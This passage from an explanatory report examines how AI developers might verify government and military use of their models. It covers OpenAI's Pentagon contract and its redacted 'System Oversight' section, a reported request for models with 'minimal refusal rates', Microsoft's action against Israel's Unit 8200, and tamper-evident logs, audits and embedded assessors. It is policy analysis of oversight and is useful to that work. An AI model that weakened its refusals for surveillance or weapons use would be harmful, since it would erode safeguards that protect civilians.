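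Much therefore depends on what the government considers legal. An analysis in Tech Policy Press infers from the Pentagon's demands that the department regards some domestic mass surveillance as lawful, but OpenAI says the department considers it illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. The added clause also covers tracking people with data bought from companies, the practice for which the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had criticized three agencies. OpenAI says later changes to the law can't weaken its limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed.

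OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model can't power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the device. Cloud-only deployment does prevent a drone that has lost contact with its base from using the model. But a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center, so the classifiers and cleared staff would still have to detect such use.

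### What the released contracts show

As of March, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the full agreement, The Intercept (2026) reported. The news site sued for records and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with four AI companies. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February 27 amendment has a section titled "System Oversight." The government redacted the whole section, so readers can't tell whether it gives OpenAI everything the company describes or much less.

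The xAI and Google documents released so far have no oversight section. This is only weak evidence that the companies lack oversight rights, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

Another document raised doubts about OpenAI's safeguards because it described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates." Fewer refusals would weaken one of the main ways a developer enforces its policy. OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this. The department also denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. Publishing the signed clause would settle the matter, but the text under the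 same heading is redacted in the February 27 version.

Even if OpenAI's staff find a violation, they may be unable to tell anyone who lacks a security clearance. The company could end the contract, but outsiders might never learn why. The threat of ending it would also be weaker than it was in 2025, because the Pentagon now has other suppliers on the same networks and has shown that it can replace one within months.

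### Microsoft and the intercepted phone calls

In September 2025 Microsoft did act against a military customer, after journalists had found what the company says it could not see for itself.

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). The Guardian's sources said the files stored there were recordings of phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In February, the Associated Press had investigated the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products, according to The New Arab.

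Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on August 15 but did not open the customer's files, because it had promised customers that it would not do so in such investigations. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had searched only its own business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents.

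Those records contained evidence supporting parts of the story, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25 Microsoft said it had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith, the company's president, said The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

The case shows that a cloud company can enforce a policy without reading its customer's data, but it may depend heavily on someone else to notice the problem. A bill for storage doesn't show what the customer has stored, so Microsoft needed an allegation to know which accounts to examine and what the usage might mean.

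Microsoft's response also came seven weeks after the first article. Within days of that article, the unit, known as Unit 8200, appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. The Guardian's account, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cited intelligence sources as saying that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft stopped providing some services.

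### The government's case against vendor oversight

The objection to letting a vendor supervise a military is mainly about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In its view, a company can criticize the government or refuse its business, but it can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

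Giving vendors this access also creates practical risks. A vendor that updates the safety software during an operation could change, perhaps by accident, what the military's tool refuses to do. A vendor that holds the logs can see which targets and places analysts are asking about, and a spy or hacker could get that information from the vendor. Vendors might also impose conflicting rules on the same operation.

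These arguments are strong against letting a company switch off a model whenever it disagrees with an officer, but weaker against verification, which doesn't require the power to intervene. An inspector who answers to Congress could read the logs afterward and report violations without stopping a mission or giving the company any secrets.

But under that compromise, the inspector would still need a rule to check against. If the contract allows any lawful use, the inspector can look only for illegal uses, and the developer's own limits no longer apply. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about which uses the contract should allow, so better logs alone would not have resolved their dispute.

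### Checks that need less trust

If both sides agree on a limit, a developer could learn, without reading every conversation, whether the customer follows it. For example, software on the customer's network could describe each conversation in a few words, leave out names, group similar conversations and send the developer only the size of each group.

To protect individuals, the software might report only groups of at least 100 conversations. Its reports would then include a program that processed thousands of intercepted calls, but not an analyst who asked 30 questions about one journalist. This makes summaries more useful for checking compliance with a ban on mass surveillance than with a ban on tracking a single person. A government might refuse to release even the counts, since a sudden rise in questions about one country could reveal a planned operation. The developer would also need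 some assurance that the software covered all of the government's use of the model.

An outside body could help to show that nobody had altered the logs. It wouldn't need to read them. At the end of each day, the customer would compute a short digital fingerprint from the day's log and the previous fingerprint, and send the result to the outside body:

F(today) = H(F(yesterday), today's log)

A government can log its use of a model in a way that reveals later deletions. Each log entry gets a fingerprint, which a standard hash function computes from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Altering even one character of the input changes the fingerprint unpredictably. If someone later deletes an entry from March 3, the recomputed fingerprints will no longer match the original ones from March 3 onward. An inspector with a security clearance can run this test years later.

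The fingerprints show that a log hasn't changed since the customer sent them, but not that it was complete. If staff use a tool that doesn't record their requests, as FBI agents did with the filter that nobody counted as a search, every fingerprint will still match. The outside body could hold the full logs so that the customer couldn't withhold them, but that would make it a target for spies.

A contract could also require the customer to audit its own use and report the results to the developer. This needs no new technology and keeps secret information inside the government. But the customer would select the evidence, as in any internal audit, so the contract would have to specify how reviewers pick requests and what they compare them with.

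If a developer checked 299 random requests and found no misuse, the true misuse rate could still be about 1 percent. For a customer that makes ten million requests a year, that would be 100,000 improper requests.

The most thorough check is to place inspectors inside the government agency that uses the model, with security clearances and the right to see logs, question users and read the underlying files. The Justice Department lawyers who review FBI searches have a fairly similar role, although they rely on logs that the FBI supplies.

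OpenAI's engineers with security clearances provide a partial check on how the military uses its model. They can see more of the work than anyone at headquarters, but they are there to help the military use the model. The Intercept quotes a clause allowing OpenAI to send them to "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands. Someone whose job is to make a project succeed has less reason to report violations. The government also decides who gets a clearance, so it could remove an engineer who asked too many questions.

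### Outside assessors and European log rules

AI companies have begun to let outsiders inspect them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The company can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports.

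OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors work inside the developer, which can't give them access to a customer's systems without the customer's consent. If their scope allowed it, they could check whether the developer acts on the misuse it detects, or whether its classifiers work as it claims. But an assessor with an employee's access sees at most what employees see, which at Anthropic would not have been enough to answer Bloomberg's question about the school in Minab.

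The European Union's AI Act instead puts a duty on the user. Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. High-risk systems include many of those used by police and border agencies. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

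The rule would ensure that a log exists, which some American police departments can't guarantee for face recognition. It doesn't require the user to send the log to the developer, so the developer still needs a contract to see it. If logs are kept for only six months, half of the year's entries may be gone by the time of a yearly audit. The Act also excludes defense entirely, as Constantin notes, so it would not have required the Pentagon or Unit 8200 to keep logs even if they had been in Europe.
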